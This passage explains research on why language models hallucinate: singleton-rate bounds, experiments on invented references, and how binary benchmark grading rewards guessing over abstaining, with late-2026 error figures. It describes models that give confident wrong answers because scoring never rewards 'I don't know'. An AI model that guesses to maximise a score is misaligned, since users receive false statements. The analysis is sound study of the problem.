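Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list if it also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the example with numbers, the learner can assume that there is no lowest number until it sees a number marked invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could help in the same way, by marking which of a model's outputs are wrong.

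Such feedback is useful when one correction settles many other cases. For example, marking −6 as invalid also rules out every lower number. Birthdays have no such pattern, so if a rater tells a model that a stranger was not born on 15 June, 364 dates remain, and the model's next guess will still be wrong 363 times in 364.

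## Facts seen only once: how many errors to expect

A model that has not stored a person's birthday almost always gets the date wrong when it answers. Its overall error rate therefore depends on how often people ask about birthdays missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but the number of facts that appear only once in the text can be used to estimate how often missing ones will come up.

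### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a training text consists of ten statements of birthdays, each drawn independently from the same source. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Darwin's, and the other three give Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement is about somebody new. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of statements that appear exactly once, which here is 3 in 10.

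We can see why by setting aside one statement at a time. If we set aside a statement about Einstein, the other nine still include his birthday, but if we set aside the only one about Ana, the rest don't mention her. Three of the ten statements are like Ana's, in that each would be new to someone who had read only the other nine.

The algebra follows the same idea. If a fact makes up a share p of what the source produces, it appears exactly once in N draws with probability N · p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all facts and dividing by N gives the expected share of statements that appear once:

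Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1).

Each term is the probability that N − 1 draws miss a fact and the next draw produces it. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws, so the estimate is exactly right on average, but one draw behind. *Forking* (2026) applies this identity to the words that can follow a given context, and notes that the estimate always equals 1 after a single draw.

Ten draws are far too few for a reliable estimate. For large samples, Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With a million draws, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, whatever the source's probability distribution.

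The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in a paper on estimating species frequencies from samples, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Speech recognition researchers later used it to set how much probability an n-gram model reserves for word sequences missing from its training text. In the four-sentence text that illustrated the trigram model, "her" and "milk" each follow "out of" once, and "his" follows it twice. Two of these four occurrences are of words that appear there only once, so the method reserves half the probability for words that have not yet followed "out of", such as "time" or "bread".

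### The bounds for arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to questions. They call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, ignoring examples that respond "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Kalai and Vempala had earlier used "monofact" for a fact that appears once.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the ten statements about birthdays, three of the five people appear once, so the singleton rate is three out of ten, or 30%, rather than three out of five, or 60%. Kalai and colleagues often illustrate their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. This matches the theorem only if "20% of birthday facts" means 20% of the statements in the text.

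The theorem covers arbitrary facts, whose right answers are independent of everything else in the data. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration at one threshold. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient training method produces a calibrated model which, again with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

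err ≤ sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N,

where L is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

The lower bound comes from the general theorem about the Is-It-Valid test. On questions that the training text never answers, a model mislabels half the candidates on average. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The √N term allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually many singletons or that the model guesses unusually well.

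The table gives both bounds for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

| Training examples | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for the best method known |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no minimum | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound is useless with fewer than about 330,000 examples, and even with a million it is well under half the singleton rate. With unlimited data, the two bounds approach 19.5% and 19.9%. The upper bound limits only the errors of the method in the proof. A real model can make many more errors, for instance by failing to retain facts from its training data.

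That method memorises the answers it sees and guesses uniformly on the rest, abstaining as often as the source does. Its error rate on birthdays is the missing mass times 364/365. If the actual missing mass in the ten-statement example is 30%, the method gives a wrong date 29.9% of the time.

The method is also calibrated at every threshold. For memorised questions, it gives exactly the source's probabilities. For the others, all the dates have the same probability, so either all of them or none of them are above a given threshold, and their total probability matches the source's.

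Abstentions lower the minimum error rate because they count towards N but can't be singletons. If about half the examples are abstentions, only about half can be singletons, so the minimum error rate can't be much above 50%.

The version that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which has no prompts, loses much less to chance. With 99% probability, it guarantees

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

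where n is the number of training documents. At a million documents, the last term costs 0.7 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for the corresponding term in the newer theorem. But birthdays have only 364 falsehoods for each fact, so the third term would cost 82 points and leave almost nothing. The older bound is suited to statements with vastly more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches state a fact found nowhere else. A calibrated model would then invent about half the lunches it wrote about.

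### Where the errors fall

The method in the proof recalls the birthdays of Ana, Ben and Cleo perfectly. Its errors concern people like Dan, whose birthday the text never gives. Facts that appear only once matter because a sample containing many of them probably lacks many others. People often misread this result as meaning that models get wrong the facts they have seen only once. The abstract of the *Nature* article makes this misreading easy because it attributes unavoidable errors to "facts lacking repeated support in training data".

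If a developer duplicated all ten statements, no birthday would appear exactly once and the singleton rate would drop to zero. But the text would still contain nothing about Dan, so a model trained on it would be wrong about him just as often. The Good–Turing estimate fails here because the copies are not independent draws from the source.

Removing duplicates, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. It would leave five statements, one per person, and a singleton rate of 100% whatever the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala mention that developers put significant effort into removing duplicates from training text, so counting singletons in the resulting text would overestimate the missing mass.

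Kalai and Vempala argue that even a very large text can contain many singletons. They say the facts that come to mind are mostly well known, whereas the notes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. The singleton rate still falls, however, if the average number of mentions per item grows with the collection.

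### An experiment with film records

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. *PNAS* published the latest version in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers. Miao and Kearns used records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records drawn with replacement. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and the researchers counted any that did not match a true record as a hallucination.

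Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by setting how often each record appeared with a Pareto distribution, in which a few items can be extremely frequent while most are rare. Gaussian and Poisson distributions had not produced a wide enough range of rates. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

The slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. At a singleton rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50%, the bound requires miscalibration of about 50 points, ignoring the small terms. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to fit an exact equation, because the coefficients varied with the type of model, its size and the data. Their result is better evidence that the hallucination rate rises with the singleton rate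 than of how much it rises.

The bigram model also makes errors when no facts are missing from its training data. Suppose the training set has 5,000 copies of a record for a drama from 1994 and 5,000 copies of a record for a drama from 2010, and the two records share only the genre. If these are the only true records, the singleton rate and the missing mass are both zero. But the bigram model uses only the preceding "Drama" to choose the year, so it gives each year a probability of one half, and half its records have the wrong year. A trigram model makes the same kind of error when it writes "She was out of his mind", because it uses only "out of" to choose "his".

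The experiment may therefore mix errors about missing facts with errors from a poor model, and the article does not separate them. The near-zero hallucination rate without singletons does not rule out the second kind, because the Pareto distributions that produce few singletons also concentrate the sample on fewer records, leaving the model fewer to confuse. Some of the rise in hallucination as singletons become more common could come from the model having more records to splice together.

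Miao and Kearns report that n-gram models with longer windows hallucinate less. A longer window does not change what the training text leaves out, so at least some of the bigram's errors must come from its design. They also found the same relationship between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination in the longer models, which suggests that the link is not specific to bigrams. But an n-gram model can produce a new record only by splicing old ones, so in any model of this type it is hard to separate errors caused by the design from errors caused by gaps in the training text.

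### Repeating some of the training data

Miao and Kearns next tried making the models less calibrated. They picked some training records and added one to the count of every pair of neighbouring items in them, as if each record had appeared once more. They kept the singleton rate fixed by measuring it on the original data. In a training set of 5,000 records, boosting 312 of them, or about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest at high singleton rates. Boosting every record changed nothing, because the relative counts stayed the same.

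A drop of half is surprisingly large, because adding one copy of 6% of the records raises their share of the text only to about 12%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the extra copies make the model overconfident about the selected facts, so it makes fewer of the uncertain statements that are often false. In Das and Srivastava's terms, such a model innovates less. It has not learned any of the missing facts, so it would still usually give a wrong answer if asked about one.

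They then tested transformers, which can still use the name when predicting the employer. They generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They further trained two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2 on samples of these biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. All four models have fewer than a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models trained on samples with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

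For the small T5 model, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Miao and Kearns also tested recall directly by having the model complete prompts such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". Accuracy on these prompts stayed roughly where it was before the repetition. With ordinary training, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but the model would have hallucinated more when writing freely.

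The timing of the repetition affected the two designs in opposite ways. Repetition at the start of training had little effect on hallucination in the T5 models but reduced it by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models, where late repetition made it worse. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40% reduction may not apply to them.

Miao and Kearns warn that repeated facts could appear where they don't belong. They also leave open whether heavy repetition would harm a model's ability to learn rules, such as those of arithmetic. Their case against removing all duplicates therefore rests on a narrow kind of fact. They say the benefit comes from changing which statements a model produces, so it may not help a user who asks about a particular person, because that user has already chosen the subject.

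### Invented references

The theory does not easily explain invented references to books and articles, because most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and Vempala expected even uncited papers to be mentioned many times, with only very recent ones, perhaps from the last day, missing from the training text. Yet models have often invented references, and in one case lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting research that contained made-up legal cases.

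This is consistent with the bound, which gives only a minimum, but it means that singletons alone would not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as another cause, since a model's parameters have to store much besides titles. If they are right, looking up references in a database should help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

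*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example similar to the spliced film records. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 returned a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist. It seems to have combined parts of several real references. A model can evidently store the pieces of many references without reliably storing which pieces belong together.

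Researchers outside the AI companies cannot count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training text, so they use the paper's citation count instead. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found that references to highly cited papers were much more accurate. The model reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations.

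*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covered 9,108 papers in eight sciences. The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked for the authors. The error rate is the share of invented and omitted authors among all the different names in the real list and the model's list. If a paper is by A, B and C, and the model answers A, B and D, two of the four names are errors, so the rate is 50%. Error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. The share of invented names among those the model gave was also higher for rarely cited papers, so omissions do not account for the trend.

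Zhong and colleagues also checked whether papers appear repeatedly in training text. They searched two open collections, of 6.1 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens, for the titles and first authors of about 6,000 papers. Papers with four citations or fewer, which make up 44% of the 1.92 million in the full dataset, hardly appeared. The search missed titles with different capitals or punctuation, so the true counts must be somewhat higher. Even so, the assumption that nearly all publications are repeated many times looks wrong for a large part of the scientific literature, so some invented references may be errors that the theory predicts.

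Missing facts cannot fully explain the errors, though. Highly cited papers appear often in both collections, and the models still made errors on them. Zhong and colleagues conclude from a multiple-choice version of the task that even the failures on little-known papers come mostly from trouble retrieving information the model has stored. This conclusion fits poorly with the low counts in the open collections. Commercial models may have been trained on more text, or the models may have recognised likely authors from clues without having stored the answer.

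If a small model and a large one are both calibrated and trained on the same text, they have the same lower bound on errors. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check the 8,913 references they produced. The topics ranged from fields with millions of scholarly works to fields with fewer than 50.

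Smith and colleagues scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well details such as the title, authors and year matched a real work. They fitted the scores of 16 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The numbers α, β and γ come from the fit. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 over the middle of the range. Across all the families, a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08.

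The models could also choose which works to list, so one with perfect memory could have given ten famous references on a broad topic without error. The gain from size therefore supports Kalai and Vempala's explanation that models lack the capacity to store references reliably. However, models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

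### Singletons and scientific discoveries

If the number of singletons indicates how much a text leaves out, it also indicates how many true statements a model could still discover. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) uses this idea to study discoveries and false statements together. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, hardly any unseen statements are true and all are equally likely to be, so a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. But science has patterns that make some unseen statements more plausible than others.

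Uzunoglu and colleagues call the plausible ones the frontier, and assume that each has a probability of being true between α and β. (These are different from the α and β of Smith and colleagues.) When a model produces statements on the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods satisfies

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries/falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β).

If every statement on the frontier is true with probability 1/4, the model should produce one discovery for every three falsehoods. For a stranger's birthday, each date has a probability of 1/365, so the same formula gives one right date for every 364 wrong ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on discoveries, both of which rise with the singleton rate for given levels of calibration.

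They tested this with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, with about 20 billion and 12 billion parameters. In the first task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the elements removed, and had to give the material's exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the second task, the model had to find a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce a specified pattern of gene activity.

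Both models made more discoveries on both tasks as the singleton rate of the training data rose from 0 to 100%. The gains were modest. On the materials task, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts for 21.3% of test materials when the singleton rate was 0, and for 27.8% when it was 100%. More reasoning at test time raised the success rate, but the trend remained.

False formulas followed the theory's prediction on only some of the data. A higher singleton rate brought more discoveries both on unseen materials from the 2024 database and on newer materials, but false formulas increased on the first set and decreased on the second. At every singleton rate, nearly all the formulas the model gave for the newer materials were absent from the training set, so new statements had little room to increase. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the newer materials contain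 a noticeably different mix of elements, while the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

False formulas also became more common as the singleton rate rose on materials that the model had seen in training. Models can memorise facts seen only once, and a perfect memoriser would make no errors on these materials. But a real network that passes over its training data once often fails to store such facts, so some of its errors fall on facts it has seen.

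"Singleton" has a looser meaning here than in the theorem about birthdays, because Uzunoglu and colleagues counted sets of elements in the materials task, not individual facts. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so if a training set mentioned each once, neither would count as a singleton. They also chose examples to reach each singleton rate instead of drawing them at random from one source, so the rate isn't a straightforward Good–Turing estimate of what the database leaves out.

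A higher singleton rate usually means more variety, which could explain the gains. To check this, the researchers built training data with 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 different sets of elements, and varied the share that appeared only once from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so the number of different sets cannot be the only reason for the gains.

Training on the same data several times removed the trend. After three or five passes, calibration on the test materials worsened as the singleton rate rose, and the discovery rate stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped models whose training data had few singletons, but at high singleton rates a single pass produced the most discoveries.

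## What multiple-choice and short-answer tests show

Outsiders who cannot count the singletons in a chatbot's training text can still test it with questions, but its score depends heavily on the format. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday has a 0.3% chance of being right if it must supply the date and a 25% chance if it must pick from four options.

### Guessing with and without options

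Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers on a test and guesses blindly among C options on the rest. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/C.

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 40% + 60%/4 = 55% on four-option questions. If the questions ask for a day of the year and give no options, it scores 40% + 60%/365 ≈ 40.2%. Lucky guesses make up 15 of every 55 right answers on the four-option test, but only about one in 240 on the open one.

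Answer options also make models' scores more alike. A second model that knows 50% of the answers scores 62.5%, so a ten-point gap in knowledge becomes a 7.5-point gap in scores. Luck makes the comparison even less precise. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random gets between 17 and 33 right about 95% of the time.

Examiners can correct for guessing by deducting 1/(C − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. A blind guess then has an expected value of

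1/C − (C − 1)/C × 1/(C − 1) = 0.

With four options, each wrong answer loses a third of a point. The model with 55% right and 45% wrong scores 55 − 45/3 = 40, which is the percentage of questions it answered without guessing.

This works only if every wrong answer comes from a blind guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options is right half the time, so it gains a third of a point per guess on average (1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3). A model that has learned a popular misconception does worse than a blind guesser, losing a third of a point every time.

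For birthdays, the deduction for a wrong answer is only 1/364 of a point. Blind guessing and abstaining both score zero on average, so even a slight clue makes guessing the better choice. A model that knows only that somebody was born in May gains about 0.03 points per guess on average, although 30 of the 31 possible answers are false. The deduction stops blind guesses from inflating a score, but it does little to discourage false answers.

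### Preferences for a letter or a position

A model that cannot tell the options apart need not choose evenly among them. Let w_A be the share of questions on which A is the right letter, and q_A the share of its guesses on which the model picks A, and likewise for B, C and D. A blind guesser's expected score is

w_A q_A + w_B q_B + w_C q_C + w_D q_D.

If each letter is right equally often, every w is 1/4 and the score is 25% whatever the q's are. Always choosing the same letter therefore scores the same as spreading the guesses, as with birthdays.

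A model that favors one letter when guessing can score above chance if that letter is correct more often than the others. If C is right on 35% of the questions, a model that has learned nothing about the subject can score 35% by always picking C. Testers can remove this advantage by shuffling the options separately for each question. Shuffling also exposes the preference, because a model that has learned the answer will still pick it when it moves from A to D, while a model that favors a letter will keep picking that letter.

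When a model does not know someone's birthday, it minimises log loss by spreading its probability evenly over the dates. The answer letters in multiple-choice exams, however, may not have been equally likely in its training data. If C was the right answer to 30% of those questions, a model that cannot tell which answer is right minimises its loss by giving C a probability of 30%. Reinforcement learning may not remove this preference. If each letter is right equally often, a model that guesses blindly earns the same average reward whichever letter it picks, so rewarding right answers does not push it towards any particular split.

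When Datta and colleagues asked models to count letters, they found both habits. Some models nearly always answered "1", and others spread their answers. But these answers were numbers rather than lettered options, and the preference for "1" may come from how common that count is, since a letter that occurs in a word usually occurs only once.

OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 give indirect evidence about whether the model favors a particular letter when it does not know the answer. If a model gave option A a probability of 90% on every four-option question it could not answer, it would be right on only about a quarter of them, and its plot would show a large gap between confidence and accuracy at 90%. The plot from before reinforcement learning shows a close match between the two, so GPT-4 cannot have done this often at that stage. The match is poorer after reinforcement learning. A letter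 preference could explain this, but so could any other kind of overconfidence.

### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Binary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

The expected score of a response is the probability, given the test-taker's beliefs, that the grader will mark it right. For "I don't know" this probability is zero. Some other response must be right, even if the test-taker has no idea which, so the probabilities of the other responses add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore above zero, and that response has a better expected score than abstaining.

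When a question has m possible answers, the best guess earns at least 1/m of a point on average. Guessing strangers' birthdays earns fewer than three points per 1,000 questions. Guessing on a four-option test earns about 250, and more if the model can rule out any of the options.

The proof does not cover tests where declining to answer is correct, as it is for many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of an explosion and asks who likely planted the bomb. The right response is that nobody can tell from the description.

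To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which contain competition mathematics
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas
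- WildBench, which scores replies to real users' messages

The other two were SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts.

Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. Language models score the replies out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

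Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration by prompting each model to report its confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination, since a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

The ten benchmarks are prominent tests, not a random sample, and some have little to do with factual guessing. A software patch that fails its tests, for example, is not much like an invented birthday. The survey is good evidence that leading benchmarks did not reward abstaining in 2025, but weaker evidence of how strongly each one encouraged false statements of fact.

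### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. Its graders mark each response as right, wrong or unanswered. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only right answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
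|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks ahead of GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on accuracy, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answers, GPT-5-mini gets 43% right and o4-mini gets 21% right.

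The two GPT-5-mini rows show the same model with and without an instruction to guess. The instruction added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, roughly ten wrong answers for each extra right one. GPT-5-mini therefore could not answer most of the questions it had left blank, but it did far better on them than the 1 in 365 expected when guessing a stranger's birthday. Many facts in SimpleQA come with clues, or the model had partly learned them.

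GPT-5-mini is also more accurate than o4-mini when both are told to guess. It scored lower without that instruction because it abstained on some questions, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that it had learned fewer of the facts.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answer will be scored. They would add an instruction to each question to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

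The penalty makes the threshold correct. If a model is right with probability p and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes that threshold equal to t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which is a misprint.) The classical correction for guessing is the case t = 1/C, where the threshold is no higher than the success rate of a blind guess.

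A test can also reward abstaining instead of punishing errors, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with penalties, so both reward the same behaviour. Kalai and colleagues used the version with rewards in their experiment because they found it simpler to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering makes sense only when one is more than 75% likely to be right.

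Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in both human exams and machine learning. The new part is stating them in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. If the penalty is unstated, a model has no basis for matching how often it abstains to the grading, so it will lose points on some tests for reasons unrelated to how many facts it has learned. An open rubric also lets a tester vary the penalty and check whether the model abstains more when the penalty is higher.

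For birthdays, a blind guess has a negative expected score if the penalty for a wrong date is more than 1/364 of a point, so almost any penalty would be enough. The exact value of t matters for facts that a model has partly learned, and it helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

### An experiment with four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change which methods a developer has reason to adopt. They used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method under test was a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know". (The next section explains why comparing answers exposes guessing.)

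In the table, the first number in each cell is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
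| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by seven points. For Gemini 3 Pro, it cut the share from 28% to 9% and lowered accuracy by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers.

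With stated rules, the check improved every score. The improvement in the third column has a different source, because when the rule was that abstaining earns nothing, the researchers used a check that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The loss in the first column was almost certain in advance, since replacing an answer with "I don't know" can never raise accuracy. The check helps in the second column, where the test has a penalty that the model isn't told about, so the penalty makes the check worthwhile even when the rules don't mention it.

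Stating the rule did help by making Grok 4 and GPT-5 more selective about which questions they answered. Without any check, the penalty-1 score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the opposite direction when told to guess, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

The models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but still too little at higher penalties. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstains would have beaten them.

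Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used one set of questions, one simple method and each provider's default settings, and they did not equalise costs, so the table should not serve as a ranking of the models. The results show which method a developer would prefer under each scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, and they did not test whether models trained or selected under open rubrics would hallucinate less for ordinary users.

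### Error and abstention figures in late 2026

Some widely used tests now count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and models could not use search. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept those that were hard for leading models. Each model is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

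The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The models aren't told the size of the penalty, so the test falls between an open rubric and a closed one. A model that is 60% sure would maximise its expected score by answering, but it might reasonably read "confident" as a request to abstain.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. No model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

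They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully right, including abstentions and partly right answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but also gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. That description can't be correct, because the two figures would then be shares of the same total and couldn't add up to 142%.

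The table shows the share of all questions that each model answers wrongly, calculated from these figures. The models were released over roughly a year.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% |
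| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test that removed questions that had become too easy, so it is not strictly comparable with the other rows. The wrong answers and hallucination rate in that row are calculated from a published net score of 67.

Wrong answers have become much rarer because the models know more, but their behavior when they don't know an answer has changed far less. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer.

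Other late-2026 models behave differently. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4% at some settings, so when they don't have the right answer, they almost always decline or give a partly right one. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is a very small model, judging by its name. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a program that always abstains has a rate of zero.

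OpenAI's models have moved towards abstaining. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. OpenAI's own figures are far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the company's launch announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day, and that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was revised from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI must be measuring different things, and their rates are hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what denominator was used.

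Some Anthropic models instead answered more often than earlier versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, but its net score improved by seven points. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had also answered more questions than its predecessor. It gained about 1.8 points of right answers and 1.8 points of wrong ones, so its net score did not change under a penalty of 1. Under a penalty of 3, the score would have fallen by about 3.6 points.

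Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited average of nine evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. This penalises guessing, but it can also lower a model's score for giving a right answer where it used to abstain. For example, if a model goes from 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% unanswered to 80%, 12% and 8%, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its contribution to the index falls from 10.04 points to 10.00.

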